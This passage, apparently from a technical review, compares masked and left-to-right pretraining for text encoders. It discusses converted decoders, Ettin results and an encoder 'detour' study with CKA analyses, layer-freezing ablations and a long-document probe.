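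The attention mask used in fine-tuning probably accounts for part of the difference on MNLI. In the study by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, the unconverted model had to adapt to bidirectional attention during fine-tuning, so its score was artificially low and conversion was bound to raise it. The Ettin decoders probably kept their causal mask, so their scores weren't lowered in this way. This explains why conversion raised the MNLI score in one study and not in the other, but not why the converted model caught up with the masked one in the first study and stayed 3.7 points behind it in the second.

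Weller and colleagues attribute the other study's result to its small amount of training data. With only 100 billion tokens, a left-to-right model benefits from learning at every position, while a masked model has not yet made enough predictions to perform at its best. With 2 trillion tokens, the left-to-right model's early advantage matters little.

The budgets that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tried allow a partial check. If this explanation is right, the advantage of starting with a quarter of left-to-right training should shrink as the budget grows:

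| Total budget | Gain on MNLI | Gain on SQuAD | Gain in retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 billion tokens | 1.2 | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| 52 billion tokens | 1.0 | 1.7 | −0.3 |
| 100 billion tokens | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.3 |

The gains in retrieval and on SQuAD shrank, as the explanation predicts, but the gain on MNLI, the task in dispute, stayed the same across these budgets. It could still disappear at larger budgets, since the largest of these is only a twentieth of Ettin's.

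The length of the conversion is another plausible cause. The converted model in the first study needed about 28 billion tokens, and 11 billion predictions, to catch up on MNLI. The Ettin decoders made at most about 7.5 billion predictions during conversion. A model trained on 2 trillion tokens may also be harder to change. Masked next-token prediction could matter too, but neither study tried both objectives. To settle the question, someone would have to take a decoder trained on trillions of tokens and convert it using several hundred billion tokens of masked training.

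Okada and colleagues' encoders, trained on only 10 to 20 billion tokens, also beat converted decoders. But those decoders had no masked training, so this result doesn't support either side.

The practical advice differs less than the conclusions. Weller and colleagues agree that converted decoders are likely to be the best option at sizes where no encoder exists, which are the sizes of most leading embedding models. They also suggest that an encoder with 3 billion parameters would probably beat today's embedding models with 7 billion or more. That is a bold extrapolation from models with up to 1 billion, and their retrieval results give it limited support, because the converted decoder with 1 billion parameters scored higher (43.2) than the encoder with 400 million (42.2).

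### A left-to-right detour for a finished encoder

*A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (Touchent and de la Clergerie, 2026) uses yet another order. It takes an encoder that is already trained, trains it left-to-right on medical text, and then returns to masked training for a tenth as long. The comparison model uses masking throughout, with the same text and computing power. Alternating between the two objectives had already helped in AntLM, a 2024 experiment with only 10 million words of text.

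The encoders were ModernBERT for English and a French counterpart, each in two sizes. The scores are averages over 8 French or 11 English medical tasks:

| Model | Text in the main phase | Masked throughout | With detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, 150 million parameters | 10 billion tokens | 58.9 | 61.6 |
| French, 350 million | 25 billion tokens | 63.0 | 64.2 |
| English, 150 million | 10 billion tokens | 77.3 | 77.8 |
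| English, 150 million | 50 billion tokens | 77.7 | 78.0 |
| English, 350 million | 50 billion tokens | 77.9 | 78.7 |

The period of left-to-right training helped in every setting, even though the final models all use bidirectional attention and don't predict the next word. The gains were largest in French, which Touchent and de la Clergerie attribute to the encoders' earlier training data. The French encoder had been trained only on general web text, while ModernBERT's training data included scientific literature. If left-to-right training mainly speeds up learning from new material, it should help most when a model has a lot left to learn. The larger French gains also fit Weller and colleagues' explanation, as does the drop in the English gain from 0.5 to 0.3 points when the smaller model was trained on five times as much text.

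To find out where the two versions differ, Touchent and de la Clergerie compared them layer by layer. They passed the same $n$ texts through both models and averaged the token vectors of each text. If the rows of $X$ and $Y$ are the resulting vectors, centred on zero, then $K = XX^{\top}$ and $L = YY^{\top}$ contain the dot products between every pair of texts in each model. The similarity of the two layers is

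$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(KL)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(K^2)\,\operatorname{tr}(L^2)}},$$

which is 1 when both models arrange the texts in the same way, even if the individual numbers in the vectors are different.

Two masked models that differ only in their random seed also diverge by this measure, so the effect of the detour needs to be compared with the effect of the seed. The detour's effect was 5 to 44 times as large in the lowest eight of the 22 layers and about the same size in higher layers. The difference remained after training had returned to masking for about as long as the detour had lasted.

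That shows where the detour leaves traces, but not whether they improve the scores. To test this, Touchent and de la Clergerie froze some of the layers of the smaller French model, so that training could not change them:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Masked throughout | 58.9 |
| Detour | 61.6 |
| Detour, lowest eight layers frozen during left-to-right training | 59.3 |
| Detour, next seven layers frozen during left-to-right training | 61.2 |
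| Detour, lowest eight layers frozen during the return to masking | 61.2 |

Freezing the lowest layers during left-to-right training removed most of the benefit, and the remaining 0.4-point advantage over the masked version could be due to chance. Freezing the middle layers reduced it very little. The benefit therefore depends on changes that left-to-right training makes in the lowest layers, and those changes remain after the return to masking without further adjustment.

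The experiment lacks a control that freezes the lowest layers during ordinary masked training. If those layers are simply the ones that have to adapt to medical vocabulary, freezing them there might reduce performance just as much, and the experiment would then provide little evidence about left-to-right training in particular. The researchers also copied groups of layers from the finished detour model into the masked one. Copying the lowest layers made the result slightly worse, and no group recovered more than 35% of the difference on the task tested. The higher layers had evidently adapted to the changes below them.

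The study again attributes the gains to the number of predictions, since left-to-right training gives feedback at every position. An experiment in the opposite direction fits this explanation. Touchent and de la Clergerie switched Gemma-3, a small decoder, to masked training and then back to left-to-right training. A divergence of 26% remained, compared with 67% for the larger French encoder, perhaps because feedback at every position overwrites earlier changes more thoroughly. But the models differ in design and language, and the researchers call this comparison exploratory.

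They also tested whether the detour helps an encoder represent long documents. They inserted an invented medical fact, such as a patient's dose of morphine, into French medical texts of 512 to 8,192 tokens. A probe then predicted from the start token's frozen vector whether a given fact was in the text. Half of the answers were "yes", so guessing would score 50%. The probe scored 51.6% with masking alone, little better than guessing, and a moderately better 62.2% with the detour.

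The start token is not an ideal place to look for such information. Under causal attention it can attend only to itself, so the left-to-right phase can't have trained it to collect information from the document. Any benefit must have come from better vectors at the other tokens or from the short return to masking. Averaging over all tokens might have given both versions a better score.

Touchent and de la Clergerie also report that the advantage was largest for facts in the middle of a document, and that the masked version's score fell from 57% to 43% as documents grew longer. These details are less reliable than the overall difference because only 15% of the 1,500 pairs of examples were for testing, or about 15 pairs for each combination of length and position. The 43% score is below chance for a yes-or-no question, which is another sign that results for the smaller groups are noisy.
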